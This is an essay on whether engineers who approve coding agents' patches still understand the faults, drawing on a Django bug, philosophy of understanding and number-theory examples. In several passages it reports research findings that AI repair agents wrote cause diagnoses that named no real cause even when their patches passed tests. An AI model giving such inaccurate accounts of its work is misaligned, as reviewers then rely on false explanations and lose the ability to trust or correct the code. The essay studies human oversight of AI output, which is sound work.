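# Approving and originating: whether people who select AI-made answers still understand the problem

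## The question: what remains for a person who approves a machine's answers

AI systems now write computer code, mathematical proofs, reports and research plans, and the person responsible for the work often comes in at the end to choose among the results, correct them and accept one. AI laboratories hand part of their own research to such systems, and mathematicians have begun to receive proofs that a computer can check but that perhaps nobody can yet explain. The arrangement is already common among programmers, who use coding agents, programs that use a language model to read files, run commands and edit code by themselves. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which 31% of developers reported using AI coding agents in 2025 and 59% in April 2026, though the later survey was smaller. The question is whether a person who mostly approves such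 work still understands the problem it solves.

### An engineer and three fixes

Django is a toolkit for building websites in the programming language Python. One of its commands opens a database's text console, where a programmer can type queries. Django starts the console as a separate program, which normally inherits Django's environment variables (named settings), though Django can pass it a different set. In one version of Django, when there were no special settings to add, the command passed an empty set, which replaced the inherited settings and left the console with none. Passing None, Python's marker for "no value", lets the console inherit the settings as usual. *A Single Patch Is Not Enough* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses this real fault as an example and describes the full repair, which takes two small edits. The code for PostgreSQL, one of the databases Django supports,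 has to return None instead of an empty set, and the general code that launches the console has to pass None on.

Suppose an engineer gets a report of this fault, pastes it into a coding agent and asks for three attempts. This is an ordinary request. *Codex Cloud Exec Best-of-N* (2026), a blog guide to OpenAI's coding agent Codex, describes a setting for two, three or four independent attempts at one task. OpenAI invites users to "pick the best approach" in its announcement of the feature, which is copied into the forum thread *Codex generates multiple responses simultaneously*.

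She gets back three candidates. A candidate is any answer, plan, draft or proof that someone may accept or reject, and here each one is a patch, a set of changes to files. The PostgreSQL patch changes only the PostgreSQL code, the launcher patch changes only the general launching code, and the test patch adds a test and a comment but repairs nothing. Yang and colleagues collected six real AI patches for this fault, each from a different system. None was complete, and they failed in these same ways.

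The engineer reads the agent's summaries, drops the test patch, and prefers the launcher patch because it is short and its summary is clear. She then copies in the missing line from the PostgreSQL patch and corrects one line in an old test that still expected an empty set. The project's tests run automatically and pass. She clicks "Approve", a colleague merges the patch into the main code, and the console works again.

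In a sense she fixed the fault, and her manager would say so, but the story doesn't show whether she knows why the console failed. She may have seen at once that Python treats an empty set differently from no set. Or she may have noticed that two of the patches changed different places and combined them as a precaution.

### Five acts

Several different acts went into that half-hour, and the engineer performed only some of them.

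| Act | What it consists in | In the Django case |
|---|---|---|
| Originating | Producing a candidate, including the search and reasoning that lead to it | The agent, three times |
| Ranking | Ordering or choosing among candidates that someone or something else produced | The engineer, mostly from the summaries |
| Editing | Changing part of a candidate while keeping the rest | The engineer, two lines |
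| Checking | Establishing that a candidate meets a stated standard of correctness | The automatic tests, and the engineer as far as she read the code |
| Approving | Accepting a candidate for use and taking responsibility for it, whether or not anyone examined it closely | The engineer |

Some institutions already have written rules that separate producing work from approving it. *AI Coding Assistants*, part of the documentation for the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system), requires an AI assistant that finds a non-trivial bug to try to reproduce it, write a fix, test the fix and state what it could not test. Only a human may add the "Signed-off-by" line that certifies a contribution, and that person must review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility. The kernel also uses separate labels for different kinds of checking. In a change to the kernel's instructions,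 Jonathan Corbet distinguishes "Tested-by", for someone who has run the patch successfully in some environment, from "Reviewed-by", for someone who has carried out a technical review and found the patch acceptable.

Answers are always checked against some standard, and the engineer's tests are a fairly low one. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) compares fifty AI patches that had passed their tests with the patches human developers wrote for the same faults. Forty-three behaved the same way as the developers' patches, while the other seven missed part of what the developers intended.

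A person can approve an answer without ranking, editing or checking anything. Suppose an agent sends an engineer one patch instead of three, so she has nothing to rank. If she accepts it unchanged without reading it, and the project has no tests, nobody has checked the patch, but she has still approved it. *Pull request reviews*, a help page from GitHub, where many programmers review code, defines "Approve" as a signal "that the changes are ready to merge". The definition doesn't require the reviewer to read or run the changes.

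People do work this way, at least part of the time. One developer in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) reports that he watches the code as the agent writes it, looks at key parts and leaves most of it unread. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of agent action, such as running a command or reading a file, without close review. So the same person can check some things carefully and approve others with little review within a single task.

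A bare approval is weak evidence of whether the approver understood the answer. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, argues that a person who understands nothing about an output can satisfy any rule that asks only for approval or rejection. He defines a rubber stamp as approval "invariant to content", meaning the person would have approved whatever the output contained. He also grants that an approver may think hard and then answer with a single word, provided someone wrote down the reasons and the approver studied them.

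### What there is to understand

"Does the engineer understand it?" is an ambiguous question. In the Django case, "it" could mean the problem, the chosen answer, why that answer works, or the system that produced the answer.

Understanding the problem means knowing how the console starts without its settings, whom this affects, and what constraints any fix would have to meet. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* distinguishes understanding a subject matter, such as politics, from understanding why a particular thing is so. Understanding the problem is closer to understanding a subject matter, because it involves knowing how the parts of a small area of Django and Python work together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people typically understand even an isolated event, such as a spilled cup of coffee, by connecting it with others, such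 as a knee jostling the table.

To understand the chosen answer, the engineer only needs to be able to read the changed lines and tell what they do, such as returning None when the set is empty. She can do this without knowing why anyone would want None there.

*Skills for the future software profession* (2026) describes how a developer may successfully integrate AI-generated code and tests without fully understanding why a design was chosen or what assumptions lie behind it. The agent's own account of its reasons may not help. In *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses*, agents wrote down the suspected chain of causes behind each fault before repairing it, and the researchers inspected these chains for two samples of fifty successful repairs. About half of the chains named no cause near the fault, even though the patches passed their tests. An engineer who relied on such a diagnosis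 would have a working repair but a false explanation of it.

The last thing a person may understand is the coding agent itself, including how a language model turns a fault report into a patch. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026) distinguishes this from understanding the phenomenon that the AI's output is about. A person can have either kind of understanding without the other. For example, a Django veteran may know nothing about language models.

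The question is mainly whether approvers understand the problem and the reasons for the repair, because the engineer will need both if the repair turns out wrong. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, similarly argue that if correcting an error changes a result, researchers can keep defending their claim only if they know both what caused the error and why the correction is right. As a working definition, a person understands something when she grasps why it is so, and she shows this by explaining it, adapting it to changed cases and finding faults in it. The engineer could explain to a colleague why an empty set did harm where None does not, judge whether the code for another database is likely to have the same fault, and identify what the PostgreSQL patch lacks when shown only that patch. How much of this she needs depends on her job. Zhu and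 colleagues observe that what counts as adequate understanding varies with the person, the object and the purpose. The colleague who merges the patch needs less than the person who will maintain the code for years.

### Two arguments

Someone who thinks that approvers do understand can argue as follows.

- P1. People who approve candidates reliably separate good ones from bad ones.
- P2. Doing so takes a grasp of what makes a candidate good.
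- P3. That grasp is understanding of the problem.
- Therefore people who approve candidates understand the problem.

The opposed argument starts from what understanding enables a person to do.

- Q1. Understanding a problem is partly the ability to produce answers to it and adapt them.
- Q2. People acquire and keep that ability only by producing answers.
- Q3. People who approve candidates produce none.
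- Therefore people who approve candidates do not acquire or keep understanding of the problem.

The two conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because the argument for approval is about the moment of decision, while the argument against it is about what happens to a person over months or years. An engineer who wrote Django code for a decade before she had an agent might fully understand a fault today while losing the ability that lets her understand it. The harder case is a newcomer who has only ever approved answers, where the two arguments do conflict.

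### What each premise needs

Only measurement can support P1, the claim that approvers tell good from bad. Somebody has to give them a mixture of good and bad candidates, judge each candidate by a stricter standard than the tests it has already passed, and count both kinds of error. For code review, *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) describes these as trusting code too much because it seems correct and rejecting useful code unnecessarily. The share of correct decisions alone can't show whether someone tells good from bad. Of the fifty passing patches described above, 43 were right, so a person who approved all fifty without reading them would decide correctly 86% of the time. The bad candidates also need to look as polished as the good ones, since one programmer quoted in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) complains that reviewers match code against "looks professional" and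 approve faster.

P2 is the claim that telling good candidates from bad ones requires a grasp of what makes a candidate good. Showing that approvers are reliable is not enough to establish it. A defender of P2 also has to rule out other ways approvers could be equally reliable without that grasp, and there are at least two.

One option for a person who approves a machine's answers is to rely on tests. A developer in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) describes handing a fault back to the AI because people cannot understand the code, then running regression tests to check whether things that used to work still do.

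The other route is to count agreement. Yang and colleagues built a program, PatchFusion, which cut the six failed Django patches into small edits, kept two edits that had each appeared in three of the patches, discarded the stray tests and comments, and joined the rest. The result passed the official tests. PatchFusion decides without running tests or using an AI model, and it takes about three milliseconds per fault. On a standard collection of 500 faults, it produced a working patch for 426, against 396 for the best single system whose patches it drew on. An engineer could do the same by merging whatever edits recurred, without knowing what an environment variable is. P2 therefore needs cases in which such shortcuts fail, perhaps because every candidate shares one mistake, and people still choose well. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* gives P2 some support, since it describes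 a careful reviewer of AI code as having to work out the intent behind it because no human author formed one.

P3 makes a philosophical step when it equates grasping what makes a candidate good with understanding the problem. The engineer might know that a good patch is short, passes the tests and leaves other databases alone, but this does not tell her why the console failed. The nearest support comes from the philosopher Kareem Khalifa, whose *Understanding, Grasping and Luck* (2013) argues that understanding requires reliable evaluation of explanations. According to a review of his book *Understanding, Explanation, and Scientific Knowledge* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, this evaluation involves considering several plausible explanations, comparing them by the best scientific methods and evidence, and forming beliefs accordingly. Weighing three patches looks much like this. But Khalifa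 makes evaluation a requirement for understanding, whereas P3 needs the converse, that whoever evaluates well thereby understands. P3 also needs a reason to treat patches, which are repairs, as explanations.

Q1 counts the ability to produce and adapt answers as part of understanding, which is a matter of dispute among philosophers. Christoph Kelp describes two camps. "Explanationists" hold that understanding is essentially knowledge of correct explanations, and "manipulationists" hold that it involves a specific kind of ability. Q1 is a manipulationist view. Its defender must show that the ability is a component of understanding and not just a usual sign of it, because a person can lose a usual sign of understanding and still understand. The defender must also say whether producing and adapting always go together, since an engineer might be able to adapt a patch that she could never have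 written. Heidari and Mohseni come close to Q1 when they count retained capability as one dimension of understanding, but they require it of the scientific community as a whole, not of every member.

The claim in Q2 depends on the word "only". It needs evidence that people who study finished answers do not gain the ability to produce their own, and that people who already have the ability lose it when they stop producing answers. Many writers make a weaker claim. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) says that a developer may accept AI-generated code without building the same level of understanding, and *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) says that developers may arrive at working code but skip the thinking that would have given them a mental picture of the system. The word "may" allows for developers who do build that understanding. Heidari and Mohseni say that people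 can acquire genuine understanding through AI-assisted processes, although they want early-career researchers to work unaided until they are competent. If producing answers is the best way to learn but not the only way, the argument supports a weaker conclusion, that approvers learn more slowly or forget sooner.

Q2 is also easy to confuse with a claim about judgement. *Althea* (2026) reports the philosopher Elgin's view that responsible judgement requires people to be the source of their own epistemic acts, so a system that hands over a verified conclusion takes the person's place. This is an objection to approving answers without examining them. But an engineer who weighs a patch and decides for herself is the source of her own judgement, even if she wrote none of the patch.

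According to Q3, approvers produce no answers. Whether this is true depends on how they spend their time. It is true of someone who clicks "Approve" all day, but the engineer in the Django case changed two lines, one copied and one her own, and a defender of Q3 has to explain why these do not count. Students observed in *Beyond Correctness* (2026) edited the AI's output themselves, gave it new instructions, asked it to clarify, or discarded the output. Many approvers also write code on other days, or on other parts of the same project. An approver may also produce an answer without writing it down. If the engineer had decided what the repair should be before she opened the three patches, she had already produced a candidate of her own.

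## What understanding is, and how it can be tested

Suppose the coding agent had sent the engineer a one-line explanation with its patch, saying that the PostgreSQL code returned an empty set, which replaced the settings the console should have inherited. The explanation is true, and she believes it. She already knew that the console failed, and now she also knows a reason why. Whether she understands why it failed depends on what understanding adds to knowing the reason. Philosophers disagree about this, and some think it adds nothing.

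### Knowing the reason on someone's word

Much of this debate concerns an example by the philosopher Duncan Pritchard, which Grimm retells in *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*. A family comes home to find their house burned down. The young son asks the fire chief why, and the chief tells him that faulty wiring caused it. The boy heard this from a reliable source in a language he speaks, so he seems to know it, but he has no idea how wiring could start a fire. Pritchard concludes that the boy knows why the house burned down but does not understand why.

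The philosopher Alison Hills gives a moral version. Suppose that eating meat is wrong because of the way animals suffer on modern farms, and that someone accepts both the verdict and the reason from an authority she rightly trusts. If a friend then asks her about eating fish, or animals reared in better conditions, she can repeat the reason but can't use it to work out an answer.

Hills built her account of understanding on what such people are unable to do. In *Understanding Why* (2016) she holds that someone who understands why a thing is so has the link between the thing and its reason under her control. She lists six abilities that this involves, which Boyd (2015), in *Testifying Understanding*, quotes in full. Applied to the engineer, they come out roughly like this:

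- She can follow someone else's explanation. She reads the agent's line about the empty set and sees how it accounts for the failure.
- She can explain the failure in her own words. She tells a colleague that Django handed the console a blank list of settings when it should have handed over no list at all.
- She can get from the reason to the result. Shown only the code that passes the empty set, she concludes that the console will start without its settings.
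- She can do that in a similar case. Shown a backup script that launches another program with an empty set, she expects that program to lose its settings too.
- She can get from the result to the reason. Told only that the console can't find its settings, she names the empty set as the cause.
- She can do that in a similar case as well. Told that a program works when someone types its name but fails when a script launches it, she checks what settings the script passed.

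An approver who receives an answer together with its explanation gets some of these abilities easily. She has been told both the reason and the result, so she can go from one to the other by memory, and with a good enough paraphrase she can seem to explain the failure in her own words. She can't answer the similar cases from memory, because the agent's line doesn't mention backup scripts. On Hills's account, these cases are the best place to look for a difference between the engineer and the boy.

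### Seeing what depends on what

Other philosophers start from the structure a person grasps. In a passage that Boyd quotes, Grimm says that to grasp how the parts of a system depend on one another is to be able to anticipate how changing one part would, or would not, change others. For the Django fault, one might ask whether the console would still have failed if there had been a special setting to add, such as a database password. It would not, because the fault occurs only when there are no special settings to add. Someone who had only memorised "the PostgreSQL settings code was wrong" would probably guess that more settings mean more trouble.

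Grimm explains this kind of seeing by comparison with arithmetic. Suppose a person trusts a calculator that 207 plus 86 is 293. She knows a truth that could not have been otherwise, and she might even accept on a mathematician's word that it could not have been otherwise. But she still hasn't seen for herself that 207 and 86 have to make 293. Similarly, Grimm thinks a person can accept that one thing caused another without seeing how the second depended on the first. He still calls such seeing a kind of knowledge of causes. In his view, the person primarily knows a relation between things in the world, which she can then state in a sentence.

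Jonathan Kvanvig also emphasises connections, though he is concerned with understanding whole bodies of information more than single events. One of his examples is understanding why the Comanche dominated the southern plains of North America from the late seventeenth to the late nineteenth century. A reader could memorise every date in that history without seeing how any of the events are connected. By Kvanvig's standard, an approver who has read an explanation understands to the extent that she connects the pieces of information in it with each other and with what she already knew about Django.

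### Two proofs of one fact

*Mathematical Understanding* (Avigad, 2026) gives a small example in which a person can check an answer completely and still not see why it is right. Some whole numbers are the sum of two squares, such as 5, which is 2² + 1², and 13, which is 3² + 2². Their product, 65, is a sum of two squares in two ways, 4² + 7² and 8² + 1², as the ancient mathematician Diophantus noted. In general, if two whole numbers are each a sum of two squares, so is their product.

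School algebra is enough to prove it. Call the numbers a² + b² and c² + d². Then

(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)².

Multiplying out both sides verifies this. The left gives a²c² + a²d² + b²c² + b²d². The right gives the same four terms, along with −2abcd and +2abcd, which cancel. With a = 2, b = 1, c = 3 and d = 2, the formula gives 4² + 7². The proof establishes the result beyond doubt, but Avigad remarks that it leaves the result mysterious. It doesn't show the reader how anyone came up with the expression ac − bd.

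The other proof uses the Gaussian integers, which are numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers (positive, negative or zero) and i² = −1. Each has a conjugate, a − bi, which is the same number with the sign of i flipped. A number multiplied by its conjugate gives its norm:

(a + bi)(a − bi) = a² + b².

So the sums of two squares are exactly the norms of Gaussian integers. Now, −1 has two square roots, i and −i, and as far as addition and multiplication go they behave identically. Anyone who flips the sign of i all the way through a correct calculation gets another correct calculation. It follows that the conjugate of a product is the product of the conjugates. Write α′ for the conjugate of α and N(α) for its norm, and then

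N(αβ) = (αβ)(α′β′) = (αα′)(ββ′) = N(α)N(β).

The product of two norms is therefore also a norm. The formula that looked odd is the result of multiplying a + bi by c + di. In the example, (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i, whose norm is 4² + 7². The multiplication also explains Diophantus's other way of writing 65. Flipping the sign in one factor changes the product but not that factor's norm, so the norm of the new product, (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i, is still 65, now written as 8² + 1².

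A slightly different question is whether the product of two sums of three squares is always a sum of three squares, counting zero as a square. The answer is no, because 3 (1² + 1² + 1²) and 5 (2² + 1² + 0²) are sums of three squares but their product, 15, is not. The only squares up to 15 are 0, 1, 4 and 9. Without a 9, three squares add up to at most 12. With a 9, the other two would have to add up to 6, and no two squares do.

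A person who had only multiplied out brackets had no basis for predicting this. She can verify any formula that someone gives her, but nobody has given her one for three squares, and she can't tell whether none exists or nobody has tried hard enough to find one. The person who followed the norms would still have to do the search above, but she knows that the original result depended on a way of multiplying pairs of whole numbers under which the norms multiply as well, so she can ask whether triples have one. They don't, because if they did, 15 would be a sum of three squares, and it isn't. Sets of four do have one. Euler found the corresponding formula for four squares in the eighteenth century, and the quaternions, a system of four-part numbers that Hamilton invented in the nineteenth, supply the multiplication.

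Avigad generalises from cases like this that understanding some mathematics means having the abilities that let a person reason with it successfully. Someone who understands a proof can justify each step, and can also discover the proof and others like it (Poincaré made a similar demand in 1908). Avigad treats concepts the same way. If a teacher says that a student understands what a group is, a basic notion in algebra, and is asked what she means, she will probably say that the student can state the definition, recognise examples and apply the theorems.

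Avigad deliberately leaves open what has the abilities, which may belong to a student, a computer program or a community of mathematicians. This complicates cases where a person works with a machine. An engineer and her agent together may be able to explain the fault, predict what a change would do and fix the code for another database, while the engineer alone can do none of it. On Avigad's account, one could say that the pair understands. That wouldn't show whether the engineer understands, so anyone who wants to know has to ask her with the agent switched off.

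### How large a piece a person has to understand

The philosopher Catherine Elgin thinks that we primarily understand a whole body of information, and that we understand a single statement through how it fits with the rest. The norm proof is a good example. It is satisfying partly because the same ideas are used throughout number theory, whereas the bracket calculation connects with very little.

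If Elgin is right, the engineer can't understand an explanation of one patch by itself. She would need to know how it fits with the way Django works with its other databases and the way one program launches another. A test of her understanding would have to cover that related knowledge as well as the two changed lines.

Elgin also denies that everything in such a body has to be true. Scientists gain understanding from idealizations, such as a gas whose molecules take up no space, and Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding a Species of Knowledge*, notes that in her view this understanding comes precisely from the departure from truth. This is a reason to be somewhat tolerant of simplified explanations. An engineer may picture a program's environment as a list of settings that one program passes to the next. The picture leaves out how the operating system copies memory, but she doesn't need that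 detail for this repair. She would lose something she needs if the simplification erased the difference between an empty list and no list, because the fault lies in that difference.

### Whether understanding is just more knowledge

The accounts so far all use words like "grasp", "see" and "control". Paulina Sliwa thinks we can do without them. In *Understanding and Knowing* (Aristotelian Society, 2015), she argues that a person understands why something happened if and only if they know why it happened.

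Part of her evidence comes from how we talk. It sounds contradictory to say that a surgeon understands why a drug works but does not know why it works. The opposite combination is harder for her to explain, because people readily say that someone knows why his house burned down but doesn't understand why. She replies that "knows why" may mean only that the person knows that some statement about the cause is true, without knowing much about the fire.

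Sliwa handles the boy and his father similarly. Before the chief speaks, the father already knows that cables fray and throw sparks, that people forget candles, and that some owners burn their houses for the insurance. When he hears "faulty wiring", he can rule out candles and fraud. The boy may have been wondering about lightning or a witch, so he learns less from the same two words. If he has no idea what faulty wiring is, Sliwa denies that he even knows it caused the fire. He knows only that something adults call "faulty wiring" did. In her view, the father understands more because he knows more. Riaz (2014), in *Moral understanding and knowledge*, agrees, holding that grasping and seeing are themselves ways of knowing, with no separate state of mind behind them.

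This works well for the fire, but it is harder to apply to someone who has all the relevant facts and fails to put them together. Grimm imagines a father who knows that his son has hives and can't breathe properly, and also knows that the boy has just eaten peanuts, yet doesn't connect the two. Sliwa could say that he lacks one more piece of knowledge, that the peanuts caused the reaction. But Grimm mentions an old worry about this kind of answer in a footnote. In a dialogue by Lewis Carroll, a tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but refuses to draw the conclusion. Achilles gets him to accept a further premise, that the conclusion follows from the others, and the tortoise still won't draw it. However many premises he accepts, he can still refuse. Likewise, an engineer could accept any number of true statements about Django and never conclude that the next database has the same fault.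 This seems a good reason to keep ability in the definition. Sliwa still makes an important point, that two people who read the same explanation can learn very different amounts from it.

Philosophers also disagree about whether someone can, by luck, come to understand why something is so without knowing why. Hills imagines a school whose history books are all wildly inaccurate except one. By chance, a pupil gets the accurate copy, reads that Stalin was responsible for millions of deaths, and concludes that he was evil. Hills says that the pupil understands why Stalin was evil but doesn't know why, because she could so easily have read an inaccurate book instead. Sliwa answers with a detective who notices the decisive clue only because a large spider walks over it. We would say that the detective knows who did it despite the luck, so the pupil may well know too.

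Someone who reads an agent's diagnosis is often in the pupil's position, because so many of those diagnoses name no cause near the fault, even when the repair works. An engineer who read a sound diagnosis would be lucky, and one who read a false diagnosis might feel just as well informed. Whatever philosophers call the lucky engineer's state, the two engineers would give different answers if asked what would happen under changed conditions, because the false diagnosis would tend to lead to wrong predictions.

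### Whether an explanation can hand understanding over

If understanding is an ability, people may not be able to pass it on by telling. Linda Zagzebski thinks nobody can, and that a good teacher can at most recreate the conditions in which students may come to understand through their own thinking. Hills similarly says that testimony (learning something by being told) usually isn't a good way to acquire understanding. Malfatti (2020), in *Can Testimony Transmit Understanding?*, calls this the standard view and identifies three arguments for it, the first of which appeals to the greater mental effort that understanding takes. Malfatti and Boyd both criticize the standard view.

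Boyd objects that philosophers have picked difficult examples. Nobody will understand quantum mechanics from a single remark, but someone who has seen a video game before can understand how to play Pong from one sentence telling him to move the paddle so that it hits the square. Once he has made sense of the sentence, he has nothing more to grasp. Boyd calls this easy understanding.

How easy something is to understand also depends on the person. Boyd describes a boxer who has fought right-handed opponents for years and then hears that fighting a left-hander is the same, except that she must counter his left instead of his right. That may be all she needs, whereas a beginner who heard the same advice would have to spar as well. Boyd accepts that no remark can give her a grasp of connections, but he argues that she doesn't need one to, because she can fit the new information into a web of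 connections she already grasps.

Boyd concedes that difficult understanding can't always be acquired like this, and Zagzebski allows that teachers help. So the two sides are closer than they first appear, and they differ largely over whether to credit the speaker or the hearer when a well-prepared hearer understands at once. The condition about preparation is the useful part for approvers. A Django veteran who reads the agent's line may understand the fault within seconds, while a newcomer who reads it gets material to work on. If the veteran's preparation came from years of writing code, Boyd's examples don't help someone who has only ever approved. The boxer example suggests as much, since she had been in a lot of fights.

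Boyd assumes for the sake of argument that the speaker understands what he is explaining, but it is debatable whether a coding agent understands anything. However, Boyd also allows for the philosopher Jennifer Lackey's view that people learn from a speaker's words, not from his state of mind. If Lackey is right, the engineer could gain understanding from an agent that has none, provided the words are true and she can use them.

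### Why a feeling of understanding is not enough

Approvers' own reports of whether they understood may be unreliable, because people can overestimate their understanding. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), the Yale psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked students to rate, from 1 to 7, how well they understood how various things work, including zippers, flush toilets, cylinder locks and helicopters. The students then wrote full step-by-step explanations of some of these and rated themselves again, and their ratings fell. Next they answered a question that required real knowledge of the mechanism, such as how a helicopter goes from hovering to flying forward. Finally, they read an expert's explanation and rated once more how much they had known at the start. Most had thought they understood the devices better than they did, which Rozenblit and Keil called the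 illusion of explanatory depth.

The students were more overconfident about mechanisms than about other kinds of knowledge. When Rozenblit and Keil asked about the capitals of countries, the plots of films or procedures such as baking cookies, the drop was smaller or didn't occur. People seem to know fairly well whether they know a capital, perhaps because the name either comes to mind or doesn't. The illusion was greatest for devices with a high ratio of visible to hidden parts, and Rozenblit and Keil suggest that people mistake what they can see for what they have in memory.

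Nobody in those experiments reviewed code, so applying them to approvers takes some extrapolation, but the resemblance is uncomfortable. A patch shows every changed line but not the launching of the console, where the harm happens. Reading a good explanation also makes people feel better informed. In Rozenblit and Keil's first study, students' ratings of how well they understood the device rose again after they read the expert's text. They had surely learned something, but the new rating was still a self-assessment, and they had just discovered how inaccurate their self-assessments could be.

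### Five tests

The accounts disagree about what understanding is, but they mostly agree on what a person who understands can do. Even the extra knowledge in Sliwa's account would show up as right answers to further questions. So we can test for understanding without first deciding which account is right. The table gives five tests, with the Django fault and the sums of squares as examples.

| Test | What the person has to do | Django | Sums of squares |
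|---|---|---|---|
| Explain | Say why, with the supplied explanation out of sight | Say why an empty set does harm and None does not | Say why the product of two norms is a norm |
| Predict under a change | Say what would happen if one condition were different | Would the console fail with a password to add? (No) | Does the result hold for three squares? (No) |
| Transfer | Use the idea on a different problem | Work out why a backup program loses its settings | Try numbers of the form a² + 2b² |
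| Find a planted fault | Locate an error in something that looks right | A patch that returns None but leaves the launcher unchanged | A "proof" for three squares that takes a multiplication of triples for granted |
| Repair | Put the error right | Make the launcher pass None on | Replace triples with sets of four |

Numbers of the form x² + 2y² give an example of transfer. The number 3 is 1² + 2·1², 11 is 3² + 2·1², and their product, 33, is 1² + 2·4². Someone who understood the norm proof can see why the product has the same form, because the proof still works if she replaces the i in the Gaussian integers with a square root of −2. Someone who only knew the original formula would have to guess a new one before she could check it.

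A person can pass each of these tests without understanding the problem. She can pass the first by reciting what she read, so the examiner should ask follow-up questions that the explanation didn't answer. A guess on a yes-or-no prediction is right half the time, so a good score means little unless she makes several predictions and gives reasons for them. In the transfer test, she can copy the old answer if the new problem is too similar, but if it is too different she may fail because she lacks some unrelated knowledge.

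A planted fault has to be one that routine checks will miss. Suppose someone changes the formula for two squares to (ac + bd)² + (ad + bc)². For 5 and 13 this gives 8² + 7², which is 113 instead of 65. Anyone can catch that with arithmetic, even without having heard of norms, and an engineer can catch a comparable slip in a patch by running the tests. People can also complete a repair task without understanding the problem, by trying changes until the tests pass or by asking another agent.

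What the person could do beforehand also matters. A veteran may pass all five tests without having learned anything from the patch she approved. To find out what the approval or the explanation contributed, an examiner would have to test her before and after, or compare her with a similar engineer who never saw the patch. People will often pass some tests and fail others, as one should expect if understanding comes in degrees.

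### A taster who can't say why

These tests bear on P3, the premise in the argument for approval that grasping what makes a candidate good is understanding the problem. A wine merchant might employ a taster who, when given two unlabelled glasses, nine times out of ten picks the one that a large panel of drinkers later prefers. She has done this for years, but when the merchant asks her for a reason, she says that it tastes better.

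She does badly on the tests. She can't offer an explanation, say whether the losing wine would have improved if the grower had picked the grapes a week later, or tell the winemaker what to change next year. She may choose no better than anyone else among wines from an unfamiliar grape. She would notice a spoiled bottle straight away, but she couldn't say whether the cork or the cellar was to blame.

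A defender of the argument might reply that the taster merely responds to what makes a wine good and doesn't grasp it. The example is then consistent with P3 but counts against P2, because she chooses reliably without that grasp. Or the defender might say that a trained palate is a grasp of what makes a wine good. The example then no longer counts against P2, but it does count against P3, because the taster has the grasp and still doesn't understand why one wine turned out better than the other. Since the taster is imaginary, the example can't show that real approvers are like her, but it does show that reliable choice doesn't imply understanding by definition alone.

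Sliwa argued in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* (2017) that moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong. *Idealization in Moral Understanding* reports that Sliwa counts even a gut feeling that an act is wrong as moral understanding. By analogy, the taster might understand wine because she can tell better from worse. But Sliwa makes her claim only about morality, and the analogy fits some jobs better than others. The taster can give a merchant nearly everything he could want when choosing which wine to buy, but she can't help a winemaker make the next vintage better. The engineer who has to maintain the Django code is in the winemaker's position.

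P3 is more plausible when the candidates are themselves explanations. Suppose the merchant gives the taster three believable accounts of why a barrel went bad, and she regularly picks the true one by working out what else would have had to happen if each were right. This is close to what Khalifa means by evaluating explanations, and it would be hard to deny that she understands what happened to the barrel. An engineer can choose between patches this way too, if she judges each one by the reason behind it rather than by its length or tidy summary. Someone could test whether she does by attaching a false explanation to a correct patch and seeing if she notices.

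## Checking an answer and finding one

The imaginary wine taster cast doubt on P2, the premise that telling good candidates from bad ones requires understanding what makes a candidate good. Mathematics and computer science have real cases like this, in which a person can check an answer completely with much less work and knowledge than it took to find.

### Factoring 8,051

Suppose someone claims that 8,051 is 83 times 97. Anyone can check this with one multiplication. Finding the factors without help takes longer, since a person who divides by each prime in turn (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) reaches 83 on the twenty-third attempt.

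The number theorist Carl Pomerance met this problem in a school mathematics contest, as he recalls in *A Tale of Two Sieves* (1996). He suspected that there was a quick way, spent too long looking for it, and missed the problem. The quick way is to notice that 8,051 is 49 short of 8,100, so

8,051 = 90² − 7² = (90 − 7)(90 + 7) = 83 × 97.

This gives a method for other numbers. Take 5,959. The first square above it is 78², or 6,084, which is 125 too large, and 125 isn't a square. The next, 79², is 282 too large, and 282 isn't a square either. But 80² is 441 too large, and 441 is 21², so 5,959 = (80 − 21)(80 + 21) = 59 × 101. The method works for any product of two odd numbers p and q, with q the larger, because

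pq = ((q + p)/2)² − ((q − p)/2)².

The formula also shows when the method will be slow. The search starts near the square root of the number and ends at the average of the two factors, so it is quick only if the factors are close together. For 8,061, which is 3 × 2,687, it would go through 1,256 squares, while ordinary division finds the 3 on its second attempt. Someone who understands the method could predict this, but someone who had only multiplied 83 by 97 couldn't, even though that multiplication fully verified the answer for 8,051. Pomerance later developed the idea into the quadratic sieve, a method for factoring much larger numbers.

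A computer can multiply two factors hundreds of digits long almost instantly, but nobody has published a practical way for ordinary computers to recover them from the product. RSA, a widely used encryption system, depends on this difficulty, though nobody has proved that factoring must be hard. In December 2026 the US National Security Agency warned that AI companies had found previously unknown weaknesses in present-day encryption, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. The agency didn't say what they were, and Tangermann (2026), in *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*, notes that no AI company has publicly announced a way to crack RSA.

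### NP and the cost of search

The Clay Mathematics Institute's *The P versus NP Problem* uses the example of a party to illustrate the difference between finding an answer and checking one. A guest who wonders whether she knows anyone has to walk around the room looking at faces. If the host suggests that she knows Rose, who is by the dessert tray, she can check with one glance.

The computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives a bigger example in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). Someone at Meta has to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. To check a list of 300 names, a computer only has to look up 44,850 pairs. Without the list, nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying every group of 300, and there are far too many groups to try.

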